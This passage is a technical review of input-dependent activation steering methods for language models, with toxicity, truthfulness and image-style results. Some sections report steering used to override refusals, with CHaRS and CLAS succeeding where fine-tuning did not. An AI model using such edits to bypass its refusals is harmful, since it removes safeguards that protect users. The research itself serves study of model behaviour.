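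Abdullaev and colleagues use this in a variant called CHaRS-PCT, for "principal component thresholding". It finds the principal components of the displacements around v̄, weighted by the plan, keeps the first L and discards the rest. The push is then

ṽ(x) = v̄ + c₁(x)u₁ + … + c_L(x)u_L

where the u's are the components kept, and the routing weights determine the coefficients c. In all three models that they examined, a few components accounted for most of the variation.

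In the insults and threats example, 2K − 2 is 2, but one direction is enough because the two displacements in the exact plan differ from their average along the same line. The average is the difference in means, (1, 3), and the displacements differ from it by (−1, 1) and (3, −3). Routing therefore only sets how far to adjust the difference in means along this line. At (8, 0), the push is (1, 3) + 2.48 × (1, −1) = (3.48, 0.52).

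Discarding small components might remove noise from the clustering. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest this helps most when they steer many layers in a row, because noise from each layer carries over to the next.

### Toxicity compared with Linear-AcT

Abdullaev and colleagues followed the set-up of Rodríguez and colleagues to test whether CHaRS makes models less toxic. They fitted CHaRS layer by layer, as with Linear-AcT, and had three models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that can lead models to write toxic text. They used a classifier and, separately, a language-model judge to identify toxic continuations.

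They also checked for side effects by measuring the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, its accuracy on MMLU, and the perplexity of its continuations, computed with a different model, Mistral 7B. The figures after ± show the spread of the toxicity results.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, continuations | MMLU (%) |
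|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B**, unsteered | 2.93 ± 0.52 | 10.77 ± 1.41 | 14.40 | 6.24 | 53.03 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 4.60 ± 0.70 | 14.62 | 6.27 | 51.77 |
| CHaRS | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 1.56 | 15.06 | 6.25 | 50.69 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 3.47 ± 1.24 | 15.17 | 6.45 | 50.21 |
| **Llama 3 8B**, unsteered | 4.80 ± 0.57 | 14.60 ± 1.90 | 9.17 | 5.86 | 65.52 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93 ± 0.39 | 7.73 ± 0.94 | 9.32 | 5.62 | 64.64 |
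| CHaRS | 1.23 ± 0.12 | 4.80 ± 0.37 | 9.85 | 5.68 | 64.48 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.17 ± 0.05 | 4.47 ± 0.12 | 9.79 | 5.56 | 64.37 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, unsteered | 3.43 ± 0.52 | 10.27 ± 0.59 | 10.13 | 6.64 | 74.26 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80 ± 0.51 | 6.10 ± 0.93 | 10.36 | 6.54 | 73.65 |
| CHaRS | 1.03 ± 0.19 | 4.97 ± 0.09 | 10.61 | 6.42 | 73.41 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.07 ± 0.12 | 4.37 ± 0.12 | 10.51 | 6.46 | 73.31 |

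Toxicity was lower with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT in every model, by both measures. On Llama 3 8B, the classifier labeled 4.80% of continuations toxic without steering, 1.93% with Linear-AcT and 1.23% with CHaRS, which is about seven fewer per 1,000 than with Linear-AcT. On Gemma the difference is only one or two per 1,000, and the spreads overlap, as Makarov notes. CHaRS-PCT did better than plain CHaRS in all three models according to the judge, but only on Llama according to the classifier.

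However, CHaRS had larger side effects than Linear-AcT. On Llama, CHaRS raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.68, compared with 0.15 for Linear-AcT. In the other two models, the increase with CHaRS was two to three times as large. MMLU accuracy was also 0.2 to 1.1 points lower with CHaRS in all three models. These figures show a small loss in every case, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that their methods do not reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model. The perplexity of the continuations hardly changed, so the steered text was probably still fluent.

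Part of CHaRS's larger reduction in toxicity may therefore come from changing the activations more. Comparing the methods at settings that raise perplexity equally would separate the effect of the size of the change from the effect of its direction.

Linear-AcT also did worse in the comparison with CHaRS than in its original tests. When Rodríguez and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, it cut the classifier's figure by 77%, from 5.80% to 1.35%. In the later comparison, it cut the figure by 60% and CHaRS cut it by 74%. CHaRS still looks better by the judge's measure, with a reduction of 67%, compared with 55% for Linear-AcT in the original tests. The two studies may have used different prompts and settings, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that Linear-AcT could have been a stronger baseline.

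The table doesn't include the difference in means, so it can't show whether several displacements work better than one. Linear-AcT is not a good substitute. In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, a plain shift left 1.38% of continuations toxic according to the classifier, almost the same as Linear-AcT, but 5.60% according to the judge, compared with 6.68% for Linear-AcT. Makarov's test compares CHaRS with the plain shift directly.

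### Image styles

Steering also works on models that generate images, where people can judge the result more easily. Abdullaev and colleagues steered FLUX.1 [Dev] towards two styles, cyberpunk and sketch. They used 512 image captions as the source set and the same captions with added style words, such as "neon_lights" or "pencil_drawing", as the target set. They generated images from 60 other captions with CHaRS and with Linear-AcT.

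CHaRS produced the cyberpunk style most clearly at a strength of 0.8, according to an automatic classifier, and its images still matched their captions. Linear-AcT needed a higher strength, and its images matched their captions less well as the style became stronger.

The researchers also showed 44 people pairs of images, one from each method, and asked which fitted the style better and which fitted the caption better. The table shows how often they chose the CHaRS image.

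| Question | Cyberpunk | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Better match for the style | 54.3% | 78.9% |
| Better match for the caption | 59.8% | 63.1% |

The preference for CHaRS was strong for the sketch style but slight for the cyberpunk style, where 54.3% is not clearly different from an even split given the reported standard deviation of 3.4 points. An automatic measure of how closely the images resembled a reference image in the target style also slightly favoured CHaRS for both styles.

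Images steered with CHaRS match their captions better than those steered with Linear-AcT, but their content can still change. For a caption describing a man standing in front of some horses on a street, strong cyberpunk steering replaced the horses with cars. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport, but a user who had asked for horses would probably disagree.

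### Which parts of the method matter

In experiments, CHaRS overrode refusals somewhat more often than the difference in means did. Abdullaev and colleagues used the same task to examine the number of clusters, the matching and the covariances.

Adding clusters did not steadily improve the results, and the best number of clusters, K, differed between models and between the additive edit and projection. Where the researchers show results for every K from 1 to 15, their main results use the value that scored best on the test prompts. The best of many values will often beat a single vector by chance, so some of the reported advantage may not carry over to new prompts. The same problem applies to the number of components in CHaRS-PCT, which did worse than the difference in means for some numbers of components.

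They tested the matching by replacing the transport plan with simpler rules. With five clusters, the number at which the plan worked best, sending each source cluster to the nearest target cluster was much less successful. When each method used its own best number of clusters, the gap shrank to about one percentage point. Spreading every source cluster evenly over all the target clusters did worse than a single steering vector, even with the best number of clusters. Some sensible matching therefore seems necessary, but it is less clear that it has to come from optimal transport.

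Finally, the researchers let each cluster have its own spread in every entry of the activation, which is closer to the exact Gaussian map. This made steering less successful with both one cluster and five. They suggest that they had too few examples to estimate the spreads well. Clustering makes this harder because each spread is estimated from only some of the examples.

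## How else can steering adapt to the input?

CHaRS changes the steering direction from one input to the next. Other methods keep one vector and use the input to determine whether or how strongly to apply it. Still others choose among several directions, as CHaRS does, but find and match them differently.

### Whether to steer

A model that should refuse harmful requests doesn't need steering when a user asks for a recipe. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which IBM researchers presented in 2025, applies a vector only when the input meets a condition. It uses a steering vector v for the behaviour, such as refusal, and a condition vector c for the situation that calls for it, such as a harmful request. Researchers compute the two from separate contrast sets. In simplified form, the edit is

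x ← x + αv if the cosine similarity of x and c is above θ; otherwise x stays the same

where θ is a threshold that the user sets. If c = (0, 1) and θ = 0.8, a prompt with the activation (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.95 and triggers the vector. A prompt at (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.32, so the model answers it as usual. The developers of Vauban, a software toolkit for steering, consider unconditional steering useful for exploration but blunt, because it treats harmful, harmless and ambiguous inputs alike.

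Steering has side effects only on inputs that trigger the condition, so those side effects depend on how accurate the condition is. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful, and the condition detects 90% of those but also triggers on 5% of harmless requests. About 73% of the steered requests are then harmless. Steering 5% of harmless requests is still much better than steering all of them, but a badly placed threshold can undo the benefit, as happened when honesty steering with a badly placed boundary lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score.

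A softer version, dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), multiplies the vector by a probe's output between 0 and 1. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues tested it in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) and found that it did about as well as a fixed strength. But their test prompts all called for the behaviour, so there was little to gain from weakening the steering on some of them.

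### How strongly to steer

A probe can also set the strength. In generation with concept activation vectors (GCAV), the user picks a target probability for the concept, and the method computes the smallest push that reaches it. If the probe's weights are w and its constant is b, the push runs along w and has the length

ε = (log(p/(1 − p)) − b − w·x) / |w|

where p is the target. Suppose w = (2, 0), b = −3, and the user wants the probability of toxicity to be at most 10%. A text at (4, 1) has a probability of 99% and moves by −3.6 along the first entry. A text at (2, 1) has a probability of 73% and moves by −1.6. A text at (0, 1) is already at 5%, so the method leaves it alone.

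Using a probe to set the steering strength for each input avoids applying one strength that is too much for some inputs and too little for others. But this relies on the probe, and the model can still write toxic text after an activation reaches the probe's target.

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), from Hsu and colleagues, learns the strength from example responses instead. The edit at each layer is

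x ← x + (s·x + b)d

Here d is an ordinary, fixed steering vector of length 1. The sensing vector s and the constant b turn the current activation x into a strength, which can be positive or negative. If s is zero, every activation gets the same push. If s = −d and b = 0, the edit subtracts d(d·x), which is the projection from earlier, so projection is also a form of steering with input-dependent strength.

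The researchers started s and b at zero and trained them by gradient descent to make the steered model more likely to produce the example responses. The model's weights and the steering vectors stayed fixed. For each task, they used 50 to 200 labelled prompts to find d and only ten prompts with responses to train s and b.

The tests of CLAS covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step maths, translation, C++ programming, positive sentiment and answering requests that the model would normally refuse. Each task had 50 test prompts, none of which mentioned the desired behaviour. The table shows the average percentage score. The methods in the first three rows use directions from recursive feature machines.

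| Method | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | 58.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| DSAS | 49.0 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Fixed strength | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| CLAS, random direction | 46.5 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| Fixed strength, random direction | 22.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 32.0 |

CLAS's advantage over a fixed strength depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, CLAS raised the score from 42 to 76 on step-by-step maths and from 43 to 65 on translation. It gained only 1.5 points on positive sentiment and lost almost 5 on writing with ornate vocabulary. Steering papers have often tested sentiment and style, which may have made fixed strengths look better than they are.

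CLAS also compared well with fine-tuning on the same ten responses. Only the steering methods worked on the task of overriding refusals. With that task excluded, CLAS beat LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, by 0.6 to 10.5 points on the three larger models. On the smallest model, LoRA beat CLAS by 4 points, and ReFT, which trains an edit to the activations, beat it by 7.

On Qwen, CLAS with a random direction beat a fixed strength with a carefully chosen direction. Much of the improvement may come from training, whatever the direction d represents. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so CLAS trains about 131,000 numbers over 32 layers, while the fixed-strength method picks one number. A good direction still added 12 to 22 points, and it can also be used to detect the concept. Hsu and colleagues found that directions learned by fine-tuning detect concepts poorly.

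Varying the strength may also change which behaviour the vector produces. For example, Hewitt's vector steered for four tasks at four strengths. This effect may partly explain why random directions work. Hsu and colleagues deliberately vary the strength within a text. They trained CLAS to make the sentiment more positive in one field of a structured record and more negative in the next, while leaving a third unchanged. A fixed strength could only push all the fields the same way.

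But at any one layer, CLAS can only move an activation back and forth along d. As the example of insults and threats showed, adjusting the strength barely helps when the kinds of a concept need different directions.

### Astra's weight edit

In November 2026, a widely read result turned out to be a case of steering with input-dependent strength. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as evidence that language models can read and write the weights of neural networks directly.

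Qwen's main problem was getting stuck repeating the same lines. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It subtracted the average activation of the productive texts from that of the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a difference-in-means direction, u.

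Astra then changed the MLPs in two layers, where each neuron adds its fixed vector wⱼ multiplied by its current value hⱼ. Astra replaced some of these vectors with

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

At α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes the activation along u. Astra uses α = 6, which reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. For example, if u = (1, 0), this changes a neuron's vector from (3, 4) to (−15, 4).

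Adding up the changes over all neurons shows what the edit does to the residual stream. With sⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited neurons and 0 for the rest, the edited MLP adds an extra

(s·h)u

The direction is always u, and the strength depends on how active the edited neurons are. CLAS has the same form, but its strength depends on the residual stream instead of neurons inside the MLP. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, eight days after Barry. They argue that Astra acted like a clever researcher using known steering techniques, and report that training a sensing vector for the same direction improves the edit further. Two of the four authors, Hsu and Belkin, also developed CLAS.

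Astra needed 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours of trial and error to choose the neurons and α. In its tests on batches of training problems, the unedited model scored about 9%. Editing every neuron in the two layers at α = 1 raised the score to 33%, and editing only the 64 neurons finally chosen in each layer raised it to 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the direction was essential, unlike in CLAS.

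Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It looks for the s with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

s·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |s·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The edit should push looping text away from loops by at least δ and move productive text by at most ε. Each solution took about a minute to compute. Barry's edit, using Astra's direction and only eight neurons per layer, scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

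The two analyses differ on how much Astra's choice of texts mattered. Wang and colleagues found that a direction from Astra's short synthetic texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's own output. In Barry's tests, a direction from Qwen's own output scored about 4 points lower on each of two maths benchmarks and slightly higher on instruction following.

The edit cut the share of Qwen's answers that hit the 32,768-token limit from 93% to 33%. Astra could not improve the maths by much on Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely loops. So Qwen's large gain in accuracy came from finishing more of its answers, and steering would probably not produce such a gain in a model that can't do the maths.

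### ACT: clustering the differences

Adaptive activation steering (ACT) uses several directions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built it for TruthfulQA, where every question comes with several true and several false answers. For each question, they average the activations of the true answers and subtract the average for the false ones. They then cluster these differences with k-means, which groups questions by the push they seem to need. CHaRS clusters the activations themselves, so its clusters may reflect topics that all need the same push.

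In t-SNE plots, the differences for six categories of question formed visible groups. For example, two categories of confusion lay close together, and logical falsehoods lay elsewhere. The differences are the right quantity to plot, but the earlier caution about t-SNE still applies.

ACT trains a probe for each cluster on every attention head, and steers the heads where that cluster's probes are most accurate. The push on a head with activation a is

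α Σ (1 − p_c(a) + β) v_c

The sum runs over the clusters, p_c(a) is the probability of truthfulness according to cluster c's probe, and v_c is the cluster's steering vector, by default the probe's weights. The constants α and β are the same for all inputs. With α = 1, β = 0, and two clusters whose steering vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the push is (0.1, 0.8).

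ACT applies every cluster's vector instead of assigning the input to one cluster. It scales each vector in proportion to how untruthful the activation scores on that cluster's probe. A question about a conspiracy theory therefore also receives the vector for logical errors.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of ACT separately on LLaMA 7B. The score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers.

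| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.1 |
| One vector, fixed strength | 27.6 |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7 |
| Several vectors, fixed strength | 40.4 |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength (ACT) | 42.3 |

The researchers take this as support for using several vectors. But if the strength is fixed, the formula adds the same sum of vectors to a head for every input, which is equivalent to adding one vector. If their code follows the formula, most of the improvement came from an edit that doesn't adapt to the input. Letting the input set the weights added only about 2 points. The rest of the improvement might come from steering more heads, since each cluster selects its own, or from the summed vectors working better than a single probe's weights.

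ACT's measured gain is also smaller when people judge the answers. For LLaMA 7B, the share of answers rated true rose from 24% to 58% with an automatic judge, but from 23% to 48% with human raters. The benefit was smaller in larger models too. Adding ACT to a prompt with worked examples raised the combined score by 7.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points in the 65-billion-parameter one.

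### IDEEA: matching by agreement

IDEEA comes from Wang and colleagues, whose plots of true and false answers appeared earlier. Like CHaRS, it clusters the two contrast sets separately and matches the clusters. It does this for each attention head, in four steps.

For each head, k-means divides the activations of the true answers into n clusters and those of the false answers into another n. The experiments used every n from 2 to 6.

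IDEEA matches each false cluster with a different true cluster. For each match, the displacement from the false centroid to the true one is a candidate direction. With n clusters of each kind, there are n! possible matchings, or 720 when n = 6, so a computer can check them all. IDEEA keeps the matching whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity over all pairs of directions.

This can give a different result from optimal transport. Suppose the false centroids are (0, 0) and (3, 0), the true centroids are (3, 1) and (4, 4), and each cluster contains the same number of answers.

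| Matching | Directions | Sum of squared distances | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (3, 1), (3, 0) to (4, 4) | (3, 1), (1, 4) | 27 | 0.54 |
| (0, 0) to (4, 4), (3, 0) to (3, 1) | (4, 4), (0, 1) | 33 | 0.71 |

An exact transport plan would use the first matching because its distances are shorter. IDEEA uses the second because it assumes that all the directions express one concept and should therefore be similar. That assumption may be wrong for a concept whose kinds need very different directions.

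Wang and colleagues offer two rules for choosing the direction in which to steer a new activation. The min-perp rule selects the direction with the smallest part perpendicular to the activation, so that steering turns the activation as little as possible. The nearest-cluster rule finds the closest of the 2n centroids, true or false, and selects that centroid's direction.

Min-perp and nearest-cluster can select different directions. For example, consider an activation at (2, 0) and the directions (4, 4) and (0, 1) from the second matching. When the directions are scaled to length 1, their parts perpendicular to the activation have lengths 0.71 and 1, so min-perp selects (4, 4). Nearest-cluster selects (0, 1) because that direction belongs to the closest centroid, (3, 0).

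IDEEA adds the chosen direction, multiplied by a steering strength, at the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues steer the same kinds of heads with a single vector, so their method is the closest comparison.

### IDEEA's results

The researchers tested IDEEA on TruthfulQA with six models. They chose the settings using 80% of the test questions, scored them on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The strongest competitor was spectral editing of activations (SEA), which replaces each activation with the sum of two projections.

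| Model | Unsteered | Single vector on the same kinds of heads | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.601 | 0.664 | 0.707 | 0.752 |

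Min-perp improved the score over the unsteered model by 34.2% on average, nearest-cluster by 28.5%, SEA by 17.4% and the single vector by 16.2%. SEA scored best on Llama 2 7B and Qwen, and one of the two IDEEA rules scored best on each of the other models.

The average gain of 34.2% depends heavily on Gemma 2 2B, where the unsteered score was so low that min-perp more than doubled it. Over the other five models, min-perp gained about 20% and SEA about 21%, so IDEEA's lead over SEA comes from that one model. IDEEA usually beats a single vector, though min-perp did slightly worse than the single vector on Mistral and Gemma 2 9B.

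SEA uses the same projections for every input, but the change they make depends on the activation. With two projections onto many dimensions, both the direction and the size of that change can vary. Wang and colleagues class SEA as input-independent because its projections are fixed, but the comparison with SEA is between two kinds of input-dependent edit, one of which needs no clusters.

The advantages are smaller or less consistent in the other tests. In the dictator game, Llama 3 8B chose how to split money between itself and a partner, and the researchers steered it towards four traits, including competitiveness and dislike of inequality. Nearest-cluster raised the trait scores by 292% on average, the single vector by 269% and min-perp by 262%. A short prompt naming the trait raised them by 272%, and a prompt that also explained how such a person decides raised them by 460%. These percentages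 are large because two of the unsteered scores were below 0.09. The average score was 0.55 for nearest-cluster and 0.51 for the single vector. The researchers chose the settings on the same responses they scored.

Without steering, Llama 3 8B responded safely to 74.0% of malicious prompts. Nearest-cluster raised this to 84.7%, but min-perp raised it only to 78.9%, about the same as the single vector. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature did best, at 91.7%. That feature is one fixed direction, so choosing a good direction mattered more here than adapting it to the input. But the same kind of method had a success rate of only 0.2% at turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, compared with 50.6% for min-perp and 45.6% for the method of Panickssery and colleagues.

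### Why looser matching did worse

The matching step restricts IDEEA to n directions per head. Wang and colleagues tried removing this restriction by finding the nearest true and false centroids for each activation and steering from the false one to the true one. This allows n² directions, or 36 when n is six. They then let the numbers of true and false clusters differ, the version with silhouette scores described earlier. Each change lowered the average scores on TruthfulQA.

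| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nearest-cluster with matching | 0.73 |
| Free choice of centroids | 0.70 |
| Free choice, unequal numbers of clusters | 0.66 |
| Single vector | 0.66 |

With no restrictions, IDEEA did no better on average than one vector.

The researchers explain that matching acts as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a method from fitting noise. K-means gives somewhat different clusters for different samples, and a displacement between two badly placed centroids can point almost anywhere. Requiring the directions to agree excludes the most extreme ones. It also means that choosing the wrong direction does little harm, because they are all similar.

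Moving each activation toward the nearest true centroid can also send too many activations to the same place. In the example with four centroids, activations at (0, 0) and (3, 0) are both closest to the true centroid at (3, 1), so none move from either false cluster to (4, 4). One-to-one matching pairs each false cluster with a different true cluster, so every true cluster is used.

This pattern is more consistent with a concept whose directions vary moderately around a common average than with one that splits into kinds with unrelated directions. It could also mean the clusters are too noisy to show larger differences.

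### Steering vector fields

Clusters make the direction jump, or with CHaRS slide, between a few fixed options. A steering vector field gives every point in activation space its own direction. Researchers train a scoring function f, usually a small neural network, to predict how strongly an activation expresses the concept. They then push each activation along the gradient of f, the direction in which the score rises fastest from that point:

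x ← x + α ∇f(x)/|∇f(x)|

If f is a linear probe, its gradient points the same way everywhere and the method reduces to a single steering vector. The gradient of a curved function can change direction from point to point. For example, the gradient of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is (3, 1) at the point (1, 3) and (1, 3) at the point (3, 1). Recursive feature machines also compute a gradient at each training activation, but they combine these gradients into one direction, while a vector field keeps them separate.

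The steering direction can then adapt to differences between inputs without anyone grouping the inputs in advance. But f is trained to recognise the concept, so its gradient only shows how to change f's prediction. The more flexible f is, the more ways there are to raise its score without changing what the model writes, especially where training examples are few.

### What each method costs

All these methods leave the model's original training alone, but they differ in the data and tuning they need.

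| Method | Data | Fitting and tuning | Extra work while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Contrast sets for the behaviour and for the condition | Threshold, layers and strength | One comparison wherever it checks the condition |
| GCAV | Labelled texts | Training a probe and choosing a target | One dot product per edited activation |
| CLAS | 50–200 labelled prompts and 10 responses | 1 to 4 minutes | One dot product per layer and token |
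| Astra's edit | Four pairs of texts, plus maths problems for testing | About 8 hours, or minutes with Barry's method | None |
| ACT | 40–408 questions with true and false answers | Clusters, heads and two constants | About 2% more time |
| IDEEA | About 400 questions with true and false answers | Clusters, heads and strength | Up to 12 comparisons per steered head |
| Steering vector field | Labelled texts | Training a scoring function | One gradient per edited activation |

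To compute the directions, IDEEA needs about five minutes on a graphics processor to record the activations, then up to half an hour on an ordinary processor for each number of clusters. Testing the settings takes much longer because the model has to write answers and a judge has to score them. Wang and colleagues tried 45 combinations of clusters, heads and strengths for each rule. At about 30 minutes per combination, that is more than 22 hours per model. Steering with a single vector on the same kinds of heads required testing nine combinations.

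Hsu and colleagues' search for a fixed strength took between 36 minutes and three hours per task, depending on the model. CLAS avoids most of this work because it learns the strength directly from example responses. But someone has to supply responses that show the behaviour, which takes more effort than labelling prompts. For several tasks, the researchers had another language model, o3-mini, write them.

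## Do several directions work better than one?

Choosing a direction for each input takes more data and tuning than adding one vector, so it is worthwhile only if it steers better. The toxicity results for CHaRS don't show whether it does, because they compare CHaRS with Linear-AcT rather than the difference in means. In October 2026, Makarov published a comparison with the difference in means for two small models. With the settings in its released code, CHaRS steered almost exactly like one vector. A version with more clusters and sharper routing left less toxicity than the difference in means did, but so did adding a nearly constant vector computed from the same clusters.

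### Every plan has the same average displacement

A short calculation explains much of this result. In CHaRS, each source cluster i has a displacement Dᵢ. It runs from the cluster's centroid aᵢ to the average of the target centroids bⱼ, weighted by how much of the cluster the transport plan P sends to each one:

Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ P_ij bⱼ − aᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the source activations that belong to cluster i. Multiplying each displacement by pᵢ and adding them up gives their average, weighted by cluster size:

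Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ P_ij) bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ

The sum in brackets is everything that the plan sends to target cluster j. In any transport plan this must equal qⱼ, that cluster's share of the target activations, so the right-hand side becomes

Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ

Weighting the cluster centroids by cluster size and averaging them gives the average of the whole set. Regardless of the plan, the result is therefore the target average minus the source average, which is the difference in means v.

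In the example of insults and threats, 75% of the toxic texts are insults, 25% are threats, and v = (1, 3). The table shows the displacements under three plans. The fully blurred plan divides each kind of toxic text among the harmless clusters in proportion to their size, so it moves both insults and threats toward the average harmless text at (3.5, 3).

| Plan | Displacement of insults | Displacement of threats | Average by size |
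|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Blurred, λ = 66 | (0.86, 3.75) | (1.42, 0.74) | (1, 3) |
| Fully blurred | (3.5, 3) | (−6.5, 3) | (1, 3) |

A new activation x receives the displacements in the proportions wᵢ(x), its routing weights. Subtracting v from this push gives

v̂(x) − v = Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ) Dᵢ

A clustered map differs from one vector only where the routing weights differ from the cluster sizes. If an activation's routing weights are 75% for insults and 25% for threats, its push is exactly (1, 3), however good the plan is.

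### When the kernel is nearly flat

The routing weights depend on the kernel, which gives more weight to nearby clusters. With the kernel exp(−d²/20), the text at (8, 0) had routing weights of 13% for insults and 87% for threats, and its push was (3.48, 0.52). With the much wider kernel exp(−d²/2000), the kernel values are 0.969 for insults and 0.998 for threats. Multiplying these by the cluster sizes and rescaling gives routing weights of 74.4% and 25.6%, and the push becomes (1.02, 2.98). This is almost exactly the difference in means, even though the text is four times as far from the insult centroid as from the threat centroid.

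The released CHaRS code divides the squared distance from the activation to each source centroid by the median of those squared distances. At least half of the clusters are no further away than the median, so their kernel values lie between e⁻¹ and 1 and differ from one another by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Dividing by a tenth of the median would raise this limit to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

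In practice, the kernel was much flatter than this limit. The code uses four clusters for toxicity and computes them from averages over whole comments. These averages lie close together, but single-token activations lie far from all of them. In the two models that Makarov studied, the median token's distance from the average toxic comment was 1.8 to 3.6 times the distance between the two farthest-apart centroids. A token's largest kernel value was typically 1.11 to 1.29 times its smallest, and the average push differed from the difference in means by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length.

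Kernel width also had far more effect than the other settings on how much the push varied from token to token. Making the kernel 100 times narrower increased this variation by a factor of 71 to 90. Adjusting the number of clusters or the blurring of the plan over the whole range tested changed it by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7.

### How the test worked

Makarov used the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B, which have no chat training. Makarov fitted each map to 2,000 toxic comments and 2,000 comments with no toxicity label of any kind. In most runs, the map edited only the model's middle layer. The models then continued 3,000 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts for up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token.

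The main measure was the average probability of toxicity according to toxic-bert, a classifier trained on comments from the same collection as the fitting data. A map could therefore score well by removing only what toxic-bert detects, so three other models also scored some of the text: a classifier trained on offensive tweets, a classifier trained on ToxiGen (a dataset that includes implicit hate), and a commercial model called JEV. Qwen 2.5 1.5B measured the perplexity of the continuations.

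A map that steers more strongly usually removes more toxicity but also does more damage to the text, so comparing maps at the same strength is not enough. Makarov also estimated the strength at which the difference in means leaves as much toxicity as the map does, then compared their perplexity at that level of toxicity.

### With the code's settings, CHaRS matches one vector

With the code's settings and one steered layer, CHaRS left 0% to 5% more toxicity than the difference in means at strengths from 1 to 3, but none of these differences was statistically significant. At strength 2, the two methods produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

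A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, so Makarov also tested for equivalence. These runs used the original CHaRS code and followed the CHaRS paper in steering every layer, with 52 edits in Gemma and 40 in Granite. The comparison method was Mean-AcT, which adds a difference in means at each of the same points. Before the runs, Makarov decided to count two methods as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity.

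CHaRS and Mean-AcT were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered toxicity and perplexity on two models at two steering strengths. The intervals for the difference between the methods stayed within −5.6% and +6.3% for toxicity, and within −0.9% and +0.9% for perplexity. By comparison, Abdullaev and colleagues reported 21% less toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on the same Gemma model.

This is good evidence that the code's settings add little for toxicity in these models. It is less certain that the runs reproduce the published ones. Steering every layer of Gemma raised perplexity on human-written text by 24% to 26%, while earlier studies, including the CHaRS paper, reported increases of 1.5% to 7.2% on Wikipedia. The different texts may explain the gap, but nobody has checked. Each method was also fitted only once, so the intervals don't include the variation between fits.

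The one exception came when Makarov fitted the maps to the last token of each comment instead of the average. CHaRS then left 34% less toxicity than the difference in means on Granite at strength 3. On Gemma it left 10% less, which was not significant. Abdullaev and colleagues' clusters of harmful instructions also come from last tokens, so the equivalence may not extend to their experiments on overriding refusals.

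### A map that does differ from one vector

The identity suggests that a clustered map can do more than a single vector does if its routing weights differ from the cluster sizes. Makarov's "selective" map does this with a kernel ten times narrower than the one in the code. It uses 32 clusters of individual tokens and a nearly exact plan.

The table compares several maps with the difference in means at strength 3. Each map and its difference in means are computed from the same kind of activations. The perplexity columns compare the methods at matched toxicity, and a negative number means the map has lower perplexity.

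| Map | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, perplexity | Granite, toxicity | Granite, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS, code's settings | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
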